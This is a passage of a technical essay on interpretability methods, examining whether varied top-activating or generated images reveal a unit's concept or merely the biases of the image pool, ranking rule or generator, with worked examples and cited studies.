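# Whether diverse activating images show a unit's concept or the generator's biases

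## Units, activating images and the concepts read from them

Neuroscientists and researchers who study artificial neural networks use the same basic method to work out what a single neuron encodes. They show it many images, keep the ones that activate it most strongly, and look for what those images have in common. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from a cell in a cat's visual cortex and found that it responded to a bar of light only when the bar had the right position and orientation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, present today's methods as descendants of that experiment.

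Often the images that activate a unit most strongly have nothing so obvious in common. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, give the example of a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. They write that most neurons in visual cortex respond to images with little or no relation in meaning. The neuron in their example might encode something very general, several things at once, or some small pattern that all three pictures contain. The variety may also have little to do with the neuron and reflect which pictures the experimenter had available.

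### Units, activations and where the images come from

A *unit* is whatever the researcher wants to interpret. In a brain it is a neuron, or the small group of neurons that one electrode picks up. In an artificial network it may be a neuron, a channel (a set of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image) or a *sparse autoencoder feature*. Researchers get these features by training a second network to rebuild the first one's activations from a few active parts, each of which corresponds to a direction in those activations. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses such features because single neurons often mix several concepts.

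The *activation*, s(x), is one number for how strongly the unit responds to image x. Researchers have to choose how to compute it. Wang and Ponce use the mean firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after the image appears. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a study of artificial networks, averages a neuron's activation over all patches of the image, so an image with one small, intensely activating patch can rank below one that activates the neuron mildly everywhere.

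*Top-activating images* are the images in a fixed collection with the highest s(x). People interpret only a few of them. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* uses a vision-language model to judge whether one visual feature explains all of a neuron's top 20 out of 50,000 images. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies a related procedure to monkey neurons, using a language model to propose what separates the 15 most activating images from the 15 least activating, based on their captions. Nguyen and colleagues describe showing the top nine as common practice, but they object that a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't by itself show whether the bird or the branch activates the unit, and that the top nine may include only one of the several kinds of image that activate it.

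The alternative is to make an image. *Activation maximization* starts from random pixels, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\frac{\partial s(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where η is the step size. The image at the end is the unit's *preferred image*, which neuroscientists call the most exciting image, or MEI. (Nobody can compute that derivative for a living neuron, so experimenters use an evolutionary search that proposes a batch of images, measures the responses and breeds the next batch from the best.) With no further constraint, the procedure tends to end in high-frequency static that activates the unit powerfully and looks like nothing.

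To get recognizable images, researchers add an *image prior*, p(x), which is how likely each image is to reach the unit. A penalty on rough textures is a simple prior. A much stronger one is a *generator*, a trained network G that turns a list of numbers, the latent code z, into an image. The search then adjusts z to raise s(G(z)), and it can reach only images that G can draw. A photo collection is also a prior, since it gives every picture outside it a probability of zero. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, place all of these on one spectrum, from no constraint at one end to a search through photographs at the other. They warn that when the prior is a trained model, a viewer may be unable to tell which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the prior.

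### How little of the invariant set a display can show

Pick a reference image, for instance the preferred image. The unit's *invariant set* contains every image that gives nearly the same activation:

$$\{\,x : |s(x) - s(x_{\text{ref}})| \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

with ε a small tolerance. The simplest case to work out is a linear unit, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

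A unit that weights three pixels by 1, 1 and 0 has an activation of exactly 1 for each of the images (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.9). The first two pixels can trade off against each other because the unit responds only to their sum, and the third pixel can have any value. If a display of strongly activating images shows the third pixel black in some and white in others, that variation is genuine in the sense that it doesn't affect the unit's activation. But it came from whatever supplied the images, not from the unit.

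The same argument holds for an image with d pixel values. If the activation is s(x) = w·x, adding a change v to the image makes it w·x + w·v, so the activation stays the same whenever w·v = 0. This single equation leaves d − 1 independent directions in which the image can change freely. The images with exactly matching activation therefore form a flat sheet of d − 1 dimensions, and the tolerance thickens the sheet into a slab of width 2ε/‖w‖. CaffeNet, the image classifier Nguyen and colleagues use in their demonstrations, takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, so d = 154,587. Nine images span at most eight of the sheet's 154,586 dimensions.

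Real units are not linear, but the set of images that activate one equally usually has as many dimensions as it would for a linear unit. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, treat a neuron's activation as a landscape over image space and define invariance by its contour lines, the sets of images at equal height. If the landscape is smooth and has no peak, pit or saddle at a given height, the contour there has one dimension fewer than the space. Their generator has 4,096 latent numbers, so a typical contour has 4,095 dimensions. They call a full description of such a contour intractable and sample it instead. For artificial units they ran 792,000 searches, which amounts to 40 images per unit for each activation level and search setting.

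At a peak in a unit's activation, the contour of equally activating images can shrink to isolated points. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' observation that activation maximization from different random starts often converges on similar images. A little below the peak, the set of images that activate the unit equally may still contain a wide variety.

The dimension count exaggerates how many images matter, because almost all of the images in that slab look like static, which hardly anyone wants to know about. Keeping only recognizable images makes the set far smaller, though *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) still describes preferred images as a few instances from a vast set. But keeping only recognizable images means imposing a prior, which somebody has to choose. Zhou and colleagues include the prior in their definition of an interpretation, a distribution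 of images that depends on both s(x) and p(x).

### Four explanations of a varied display

Back to the centipede, the truck and the bridge. The cues suggested below are invented, but the kinds of unit are not.

The unit may respond to one broad concept, such as long things made of repeated segments. Olah and colleagues show a neuron that responds to many kinds of ball, even though the balls look quite different. If the centipede unit is like this, other long, segmented things, such as a goods train, a spine or a string of sausages, should activate it even when they look unlike anything in the display. A parked van should not activate it, even if it closely resembles the truck.

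The unit may respond to several unrelated concepts, in which case researchers call it *polysemantic*. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for separating the concepts in such units, uses the example of a unit for dogs, violins and oceans. The usual explanation is superposition, in which several concepts share one neuron because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. If the unit is polysemantic, other centipedes, trucks and bridges should all activate it, while the train and the sausages should activate it no more than a random picture would. A *facet* is one of several distinct kinds of image that activate the same unit, whether or not they share a concept. A dog's face in close-up and a whole dog in profile are two facets of one concept, while faces and car bodies have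 no concept in common, so finding that a unit has facets does not by itself show that it is polysemantic.

A third possibility is that the unit responds to a *local motif*, a small visual pattern that appears in many objects. For example, a centipede's legs, a truck's radiator grille and a bridge's girders can all form a row of dark parallel bars. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron whose optimized image suggested the top of a dog's head. More varied optimized images, some without eyes, suggested fur texture instead, and the photographs that activated the neuron included a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of fur. If a local motif explains the centipede unit, the unit should respond to the bars alone on a plain grey background and stop responding to the centipede when its legs are edited out. Wang and Ponce think shared motifs fit their recordings better than unrelated concepts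 do, but they don't rule out unrelated concepts.

The motif that activates a unit can be hard to locate in some networks, because information moves between patches and the most active patch may not contain the motif. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes a feature labelled "Despair" that reached its highest activation on a piece of background floor. Estimates of how much each part of the image contributed to the activation pointed to some spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

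The remaining explanation is that the variety comes from the procedure. Photographs of birds often include branches, and a generator that has learned to draw objects may draw an object around any texture. Some methods push the images in a display to differ, which Olah and colleagues note can make unrelated things, such as eyes, appear. A top-20 list has twenty entries even if the unit responds strongly to only three images in the collection, and the person naming the common theme may be able to find one in any twenty pictures. If this explanation is right, the same unit should yield a different assortment when the collection or generator changes, and swapping the varying parts between images should leave the activation unchanged. A *null run*, in which the researcher repeats the whole procedure without a real unit, should produce a display about as varied as the original.

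More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A unit may respond to two motifs, while much of the variety a viewer sees comes from the surroundings in which the photo collection happened to show each one. Looking longer at the original images cannot show which explanations are true, because all four try to account for those same images. New images can, but only if they separate the possible concepts. Most photographs cannot separate "segmented things" from "parallel bars", because long segmented things usually show rows of bars. Distinguishing the two takes unusual images, such as a centipede without legs, or bars floating on a grey background.

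### Three meanings of semantic scope

A unit's *semantic scope* is the range of image content it responds to. The term can refer to the natural images that activate the unit, or to all possible images that do, including ones that would never occur as photographs. People also use it, usually without saying so, to mean what the rest of the network uses the unit for. An image of a legless centipede is hardly natural, so whether the unit's response to it matters depends on which meaning is intended.

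Natural images and optimized images can give contradictory answers about a unit's concept. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered a network so that one of its units responds to feathers in photographs, while activation maximization on the same unit produces a donut. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimized images and switches the unit between two inputs. Because they altered the network deliberately, this result is not evidence that ordinary units behave this way. But they also found that optimized images pass through unmodified networks largely along different paths from natural ones.

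How a network uses a unit is a separate question from what activates it. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) traced how each neuron in CLIP, a network that matches images with text, contributes to the output through later layers. Any one neuron's contribution was significant in fewer than 2% of images, and replacing it with an average value in the other images hardly changed classification accuracy. The concepts they recovered from a neuron's effect on the output were often unrelated to each other, such as ships and cars. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) makes a similar distinction in language models, scoring each feature separately for its relation to the model's input and to its output.

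In one small network, all three meanings differ for the same units. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, trained it to estimate a surface's curvature from the shading in an image. It had 122 input units, 27 hidden units and 24 output units, and it learned from 2,000 images of smoothly curved surfaces lit from various directions. After about 40,000 presentations, its outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values.

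Each middle unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an S-shaped curve, so it is very nearly the linear unit from before, with d = 122. Of all possible images, those that drive it hardest match its pattern of weights. For most of these units, the pattern was a bar or an edge at some orientation, much like those preferred by the cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found. The network's training images, which serve as the natural images here, contained no bars or edges because Sejnowski and Lehky had excluded sharp boundaries. In those images, gradual shading activated the units. The connections to the output layer showed that the network used some units to signal the direction in which the surface curved most and others to signal whether it was convex or concave.

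An experimenter who probed one of these units with bars of light would have classified it as an edge detector. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) concluded in *Network model of shape-from-shading* that it is hard to deduce a neuron's function from the stimuli that drive it, and that one also needs to know its "projective field", the connections it makes to later stages. Even in their tiny network, some units had irregular weights whose purpose was not apparent when each unit was examined alone. For a neuron like the one that responds to the centipede, the truck and the bridge, an experimenter usually has no map of the later connections. The three photographs are then evidence about its scope only among the natural images that somebody chose to show it.

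## How the pool of images decides which activating images are seen

A centipede will never appear among a unit's activating images if the pool contains none, however strongly the unit would respond to one, and if the pool contains a few centipedes and thousands of trucks, the display will usually be full of trucks even if the unit responds equally to both. Zhou and colleagues derive formulas for how a unit's activations combine with the pool of candidate images to determine which images appear. They offer the formulas as a theory of how to interpret a unit, but anyone can also use them to work out how much of a display comes from the pool.

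### Two rules for selecting images

Let p(x) be the share of the pool that image x makes up, and q(x) the probability of meeting x in the display. Zhou and colleagues look for the q that concentrates on strongly activating images while departing as little as possible from p. They want to stay near p because people can make sense of natural images. Their measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

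$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

which is zero if q and p are identical and large if q gives a lot of weight to images that are rare in p.

Suppose first that every image in the display must have an activation above a cutoff m. Call the set of such images E, and let p(E) be its share of the pool. Throwing out everything else and scaling up the remainder gives a smaller pool, p_E(x) = p(x)/p(E). For any q that gives no weight to images outside E,

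$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_E)-\log p(E)$$

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the term before it reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p_E. The best choice is therefore

$$q_{\text{hard}}(x)=\begin{cases}p(x)/p(E) & \text{if } s(x)>m\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In practice, a researcher discards every image at or below the cutoff and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Looking at the top nine images is nearly the same, with the cutoff just below the ninth-highest activation.

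The softer rule requires only that the average activation in the display reach m. The solution weights each image by an exponential of its activation:

$$q_\beta(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

where Z(β) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take any other distribution q and write out its divergence from q_β, which cannot be negative:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s]+\log Z(\beta)\;\ge\;0$$

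If q meets the target, its average activation 𝔼_q[s] is at least m, so KL(q‖p) is at least βm − log Z(β). When q_β has an average activation of exactly m, KL(q_β‖p) equals that bound, so no other distribution that meets the target is as close to the pool. The number β sets how steeply the weight rises with activation. At β = 0 the display is a random sample of the pool, and reaching a higher target requires a higher β.

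### Equal activation, unequal display

Take two images that activate the unit equally. Under the cutoff rule, either both survive or neither does, and the same p(E) divides both. Under the soft rule, both get the same multiplier. Provided the images can appear at all, both formulas imply

$$\frac{q(x_1)}{q(x_2)}=\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}$$

and the unit has dropped out of the equation. Within an invariant set, the mix of images in a display is simply the pool's mix. The tolerance ε in the definition of that set loosens this a little: two of its images can differ in activation by up to 2ε, so the soft rule can change their ratio by a factor of at most e^(2βε).

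Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 for any image of a wheel or an orange and 0 for everything else, and β = 2. Before rescaling, the soft rule multiplies the shares of wheels and oranges by e⁶, about 403, and leaves all other shares unchanged. If the pool is 10% wheels and 0.1% oranges, then Z = 0.101 × 403.4 + 0.899 ≈ 41.6, and the display is 96.9% wheels, 1.0% oranges and about 2% other things. If the pool is 1% wheels and 1% oranges, the display is 44.6% wheels, 44.6% oranges and about 11% other things.

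A person who saw the first display would call this a wheel unit, but the second display of the same unit would suggest that it responds to round things, or perhaps that it is polysemantic.

Someone who knows what the pool contains can correct the distortion by comparing each object's share of the display with its share of the pool. In the first case, wheels went from 10% of the pool to 96.9% of the display, and oranges went from 0.1% to 0.97%. Both shares increased 9.7-fold, which correctly indicates that the unit responds equally to both objects. But this comparison requires counting the oranges in the pool and displaying enough images to estimate a share of 1%. Under the cutoff rule, nine images drawn from the first pool include no orange 91% of the time. The researcher would need about 300 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

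### What the soft rule improves

Real units seldom give exactly equal activations, so the choice of rule matters. Zhou and colleagues object to hard cutoffs for several reasons. Strong activations are usually rarer than moderate ones, so most images that pass a cutoff barely pass it. A small change in the cutoff can also replace many of them. And for the same average activation, a cutoff makes the displayed images differ more from the pool than the soft rule does.

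Zhou and colleagues tested these claims on a toy problem in which the "images" are points in a plane, grouped in four clusters around (±2, ±2). The "activation" depends only on a point's direction from the centre. It is 0 towards the upper right, 8 in the opposite direction and 4 at right angles to these, so by symmetry it averages 4 over the whole pool. They adjusted the two rules until both gave an average activation of 5, then 6, then 7, and compared the results.

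At an average of 7, the total variation distance from the pool was 0.62 for the cutoff display and 0.51 for the soft display. This distance is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event, so 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Raising the target by a further 0.08 shifted the cutoff display by 0.035 and the soft display by 0.019. Of the points above the cutoff, 1.9% lay within 0.05 of it in the cutoff display and 0.8% in the soft display. At an average of 5, these shares were nearly equal, at 1.03% and 1.01%.

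The soft rule's smaller distance from the pool is expected, since Zhou and colleagues derived the rule by minimizing a closely related distance. The cutoffs in the toy problem are also much milder than those in ordinary practice. For a cutoff, the total variation distance from the pool equals the share of the pool removed, so the three cutoffs removed about 20%, 42% and 62% of the points. A list of the top 20 among 50,000 photographs removes 99.96%. The evidence for cutoffs that severe is a proof that assumes activations follow a bell curve. By its formula, when the target rises, a display with the cutoff at the mean changes about three times as fast as a soft display, and one with the cutoff two standard deviations above the mean changes almost seven times as fast.

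With a finite collection, the soft rule can act much like a cutoff. If the three most activating photographs have activations of 10, 9 and 8 and β = 2, the first gets 87% of their combined weight and the third less than 2%. As β grows, all the weight moves to the most activating photograph. The soft rule usefully removes an arbitrary threshold, but no value of β changes the ratio of wheels to oranges, so the result depends on the pool as much as before.

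### Birds, branches and the top nine

Photographs have correlations of their own, such as the bird on a branch in Nguyen and colleagues' example. Suppose a unit responds equally to every bird, with or without a branch. Its activation is then constant across the pool's bird photographs, so branches appear in the display as often as they do in those photographs.

If 60% of those bird photographs include a branch, the chance that all nine top images include one is 0.6⁹, or 1%, so a viewer who sees nine branches has good reason to suspect that the branch matters. If 90% include a branch, the chance is 39%, and nine branches are weak evidence that it does. The display looks the same in both cases, and few viewers know how often birds and branches appear together in the collection.

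When a unit's top images show birds on branches, a researcher can often use the pool to tell whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch, because the pool usually also contains birds in flight and bare branches. The researcher can compare the unit's activations on these photographs. They may never appear among the top nine, so the researcher has to search for them by content and then look up their activations, which reverses the usual order. If every photographed bird had a branch under it, adding more photographs would not help.

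Nguyen and colleagues also complain that the top nine images may show only one facet of a unit. This problem has two causes. One is that some kinds of image are more common in the collection, which can outweigh the unit's stronger response to a rarer kind. Suppose that a collection contains 5,000 wheels and 50 oranges, that activations within each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the average orange activates the unit one standard deviation more than the average wheel. The top nine will still contain about eight wheels and one orange, because the much larger group has more extreme members.

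The other cause is ranking. If the collection has 500 images of wheels and 500 of oranges, and the average activation for wheels is one standard deviation higher, most top-nine lists will contain no orange, although a typical orange still activates the unit far more than an unrelated picture. Nguyen and colleagues mention a CaffeNet unit that responds to the faces of both people and lions. A researcher who saw only one kind of face in the top nine could not tell whether the unit didn't respond to the other kind, responded to it a little less, or was shown few images of it.

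Some informative images are missing from the collection. Nguyen and colleagues point out that image space is vast and that many pictures that would activate a unit may not exist in any dataset. Chance can also exclude ordinary content. If one photograph in 50,000 shows a certain kind of scene, a random collection of 50,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. A larger collection reduces that risk, but odd combinations such as the legless centipede will still be very rare.

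### One neuron in four collections of text

If the pool matters this much, changing it should sometimes change what a unit appears to mean. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave a well-known demonstration with text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied a 2018 language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and searched four datasets, containing 624,712 sentences in all, for the sentences that activated it most.

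Among Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event. Among sentences from novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each list had an obvious theme, and a researcher with only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt that the neuron responded to that theme.

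To find out how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets but in only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real features of the sentences. However, they didn't carry over from one dataset to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

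They also tried random directions, which mix all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the resulting sentence sets. This is close to a null run, because there is no reason to think BERT uses an arbitrary mixture for anything. A clear theme among a neuron's ten top-activating sentences was therefore no evidence that the neuron was special.

They trace the effect to three sources. First, the datasets occupy such separate regions of the model's 768-dimensional space that a linear classifier can tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. Second, sentences with similar content lie close together within each region. The sentences in a dataset that lie furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and have something in common, but what they share depends on the dataset. Third, annotators make errors. The annotator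 who found the most patterns per direction reported almost three times as many as the one who found the fewest, so annotators may have imagined some of them.

Merging the datasets would often not have helped. In 62% of the comparisons between two datasets, every sentence in one top ten had a higher activation than every sentence in the other. The top ten of the merged collection would then have come entirely from one dataset, and the viewer would again have seen a single theme.

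Some tendencies held across all four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, and of 1.9% in all four. Those 1.9% are better candidates for what the neurons encode in general, but they mostly involve words such as "can", "is" and "are", which make uninformative labels.

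Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, which is now an old and small model, and left images to later work. But their explanation isn't specific to language, because the effect requires only that datasets differ and that the model places similar inputs close together. Their advice to test an interpretation on several datasets is easy to follow with photographs.

### A feature that changes with the level of activation

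Even when the pool stays the same, the interpretation of a unit can also depend on which level of activation is examined. Zhou and colleagues studied a sparse autoencoder feature in DINOv3, a vision model, whose highest-activating photographs suggest tennis. To see more of the range, they used a generator to make images at increasing levels of activation. At lower levels, the images showed green, court-like surfaces with line markings, often without a clear ball. At higher levels, they consistently contained a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more.

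Zhou and colleagues conclude that extreme activations can overemphasize one part of what a feature responds to, here the ball rather than the court. That is plausible. If a court activates the feature moderately and a ball activates it strongly, the top four images will show balls, and courts will appear only as often as they occur together with balls.

The images allow other explanations, though. A court and a tennis ball both have white lines on a green or yellowish-green background, so the feature might respond to that local pattern, which is concentrated in a close-up of a ball. Or it might respond only to balls, with faint traces of one in the lower-activation images. Testing images of an empty court and of a ball on a kitchen table would help separate these possibilities. The example still makes a good case for looking beyond the top-activating images, but it covers only one feature,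 and its images came from a generator with its own biases about what appears on a tennis court.

### Precision and recall of a label

Researchers had looked beyond a unit's most activating images before, with discouraging results. In 2015, a group studying image classifiers showed raters the 60 photographs that activated each unit most, and called the unit an "object detector" if more than 75% of those photographs showed the same kind of object. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues applied a similar criterion to AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that CaffeNet is a version of. They then tested the same units on all the other photographs.

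The pool consisted of the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, out of about 1.3 million in 1,000 categories. One unit looked like an excellent detector of monarch butterflies because 59 of its top 60 images were monarchs. But the pool contained 1,241 monarchs, so the top 60 included only 5% of them. The others were spread over the whole range of activation. The highest activation was 95, but the average for monarchs was 39, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

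*Precision* is the share of images above a threshold that fit the label, here 59 out of 60. *Recall* is the share of images fitting the label that are above the threshold, here 59 out of 1,241. A display of top-activating images gives an estimate of precision but no information about recall. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also lets in images that don't fit the label. For every AlexNet unit that Gale and colleagues tested, at most 8% of the images in its category activated it more strongly than every image from outside the category.

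They conclude that the unit responds to some unknown features that occur more often in monarchs than in other categories. An orange-and-black pattern could be one of them. This is a weaker claim than "monarch detector", but the top 60 images were still informative. Monarchs made up 0.17% of the pool and 98% of the top 60. No quirk of the pool can explain this roughly 570-fold increase, so the unit clearly has something to do with monarchs. But the top 60 don't show that it responds to all monarchs, or only to monarchs.

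Precision depends on the pool. At the threshold that best separates the categories, the share of monarchs above it exceeded the share of other images above it by 82 percentage points. Suppose the two shares were 87% and 5%. That is quite a good separation, but 5% of the other 720,295 images is about 36,000, compared with some 1,080 monarchs, so only 3% of the images above the threshold would be monarchs. In a pool of half monarchs, the same unit and threshold would have a precision of 95%.

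A scoring method for labels should penalize both labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 measures do this. They begin with an invented unit that activates on pets. In a collection of six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo), it activates on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Activating images that fit the label | Images fitting the label that activate the unit | Overlap |
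|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Gale and colleagues call the first column of percentages precision and the second recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* swaps the names, since it measures how well the label predicts the unit. Someone who checks only the activating images will find "animal" as good a label as "pet", and would need to see the bear, the monkey or the flamingo to tell the two labels apart. The overlap is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either. It is perfect only for "pet".

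Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general tests. In the first, they doubled the number of labeled images by adding the label to others chosen at random, which made the label too broad. In the second, they removed the label from half the images that had it, which made it too narrow. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. They ran the tests on units in vision and language models and on idealized units that matched a concept perfectly.

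Checking only the most activating images failed the first test for every unit, because the score never fell when the label became too broad. Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests, including the overlap and the ordinary correlation between label and activation. In a separate comparison on units whose correct labels were already known, such as the output units of a classifier, correlation ranked correct labels above wrong ones better than any other measure.

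Some researchers save effort by computing the correlation on a sample that is half top-activating images and half random ones, but this popular compromise also failed. With 25 of each, the score fell for only 60% of units when the label became too broad, compared with over 99% when the sample was representative. This is because the random half often contains none of the falsely labeled images. If a unit activates on one image in a thousand, randomly doubling the number of images its label covers adds false labels to about one image in a thousand, and 25 random images will include one of those only 2.5% of the time.

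Even when a measure passes both tests, its score depends on the pool. If the unit for wheels and oranges is labeled "wheels", the overlap in the pool with 10% wheels and 0.1% oranges is 0.10/0.101, or 0.99, and the correlation is also 0.99. In the pool with 1% of each, the overlap falls to 0.5 and the correlation to 0.7. Scoring over all the images reveals when a label is too broad, but omitting a facet that is rare in the pool barely lowers the score.

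### What photographs do well

An artificial network is trained on photographs and receives more of them in use, and a monkey's visual system developed in a world that looks roughly like them. A unit's response to a photograph of a spoon therefore shows how the unit behaves in ordinary operation. An optimized image may activate the unit more strongly than any natural scene could, in which case researchers need a further argument to connect the response with what the unit normally does.

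A collection of photographs also covers the whole range of activation, including zero, so it contains counterexamples even if nobody set out to find them. The 72 monarch photographs that left the butterfly unit inactive are among the most informative images in that study, and activation maximization would never have produced them. Zhou and colleagues' generator can target lower activations, as the tennis feature shows, but only if a researcher specifies them.

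A researcher can also label the photographs in a collection, count how common wheels and oranges are, and divide out those frequencies, or draw equal numbers of each before ranking the images. But the researcher must have thought to label oranges, and balancing a pool by object category does not balance it by local motif. Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests on generated images rely on measures that do not detect when a label is too narrow. These tests use the prompt that produced an image as its label, but the prompt lists only part of what the image shows. A picture made for the prompt "park" may well contain a dog.

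For someone studying thousands of units, scanning photographs may take less time than generating images. Zhou and colleagues report that a full scan of ImageNet took 4,252 seconds on one high-end graphics processor, while their own method generated an image in 96 seconds. But a single scan can record the activations of every unit in a layer, whereas a generator has to run again for each unit and each image.

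The serious limitation is that photographs show things only in combinations people have photographed. To get any other combination, a researcher has to edit a photograph or create a new image.

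## How a generator shapes the images it makes for a unit

Activation maximization could in principle produce whatever image activates a unit most, even one that few photographs resemble, such as a row of dark bars on plain grey. In practice, the search needs a prior, such as a generator, to keep it from producing static, and that prior limits which images the search can find, much as a photo collection does. The generator's limits are harder to inspect because a researcher can count the wheels in a collection of photographs but can't list everything a generator is able to draw.

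### Why an unrestricted search ends in static

For small changes to an image, an artificial unit behaves much like the linear unit from earlier. A small change v alters the activation by about w·v, where w is now the derivative of the activation at that image. Suppose that each of the 154,587 weights for a CaffeNet image is either +0.0001 or −0.0001, with no spatial pattern. Raising each pixel value by one step where its weight is positive, and lowering it by one step where its weight is negative, increases the activation by about 15.5. An arbitrary pattern of equally small changes typically alters it by √154,587 × 0.0001, or about 0.04. The matched change has almost 400 times the effect, yet it would be invisible to a person and would look like static if amplified. A smooth change, such as brightening the left half of the picture, has no more effect than an arbitrary one.

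The weights of real networks have some spatial pattern, but part of it comes from how the networks compute. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) cite earlier work showing that each block of convolutional layers adds a checkerboard pattern to the derivative. Many such blocks lie between a deep unit and the image. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimized images for early layers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, even a naive version of their method gave clear pictures.

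The static is a correct result of the search, since the unit does respond to it. But people can't interpret it, and the network will probably never receive such an image in ordinary use.

### A penalty works as a prior

Researchers first dealt with static by subtracting a penalty R(x) for some undesirable property of the image, such as large differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_x\,\big[s(x)-\lambda R(x)\big]$$

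The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Zhou and colleagues point out that the same image also maximizes the exponential of this quantity, which splits into two factors:

$$e^{\,s(x)-\lambda R(x)}=e^{\,s(x)}\times e^{-\lambda R(x)}$$

The second factor doesn't depend on the unit. It assigns every image a weight in advance, so it acts as a prior, and the product is the soft weighting formula with β = 1. If λ = 1, an image with a penalty of 5 has 1/148 of the prior weight of an image with no penalty and needs 5 more points of activation to make up for that.

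A penalty can create an apparent preference that the unit doesn't have. Take a linear unit whose input is a ring of pixels and which gives equal weight to a fine pattern that alternates between light and dark at every pixel and a gentle wave that repeats every 20 pixels. Let the penalty R be half the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. At the optimum, the strength of each pattern equals its weight divided by the product of λ and its roughness, which is 4 for the fine pattern and 4 sin²(π/20) ≈ 0.098 for the wave. The preferred image therefore contains 41 times as much of the wave as of the fine pattern. A viewer would conclude that the unit responds to gentle waves, although it responds equally to both patterns.

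The optimized image can also be unlike anything the prior would normally produce. If each pixel's value is drawn independently from the same bell curve, the most probable image is uniform grey, but a random draw always looks like static. Zhou and colleagues argue that activation maximization has the same weakness because it returns the peak of a distribution, which may be very unrepresentative in a space with many dimensions.

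Researchers usually choose the penalties by looking at the results. Szokalski and Modrzejewski describe a sparse autoencoder feature whose generated image was a muddy, crowd-like texture when they constrained the search weakly. When they required the activation to survive stronger random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, the image showed something like cables. They suggest that the stronger constraint helped the search escape an uninformative peak. That may be right, but the two images suggest different concepts for the same feature. The best reason to prefer cables is that the dataset images that activated the feature also contained cable-like structures.

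### Searching through a generator's code

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy, Brox and colleagues replaced such hand-made penalties with a trained generator. Dosovitskiy and Brox had built the generator earlier to run part of CaffeNet backwards.

The generator was trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their activations at fc6, a layer of CaffeNet whose units receive information from the whole image. These 4,096 activations served as the code. Training adjusted the generator so that each image it produced was close to the original photograph, both in its pixels and in its activations at an earlier layer of CaffeNet. Training also adjusted it so that the discriminator, another network that was learning to tell generated images from photographs, would classify its images as photographs.

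To visualize a unit, Nguyen and colleagues left the generator G unchanged and adjusted only the code z. At each step G draws an image, the network under study computes the unit's activation for it, and the chain rule carries the derivative back to the code:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z}=\left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}$$

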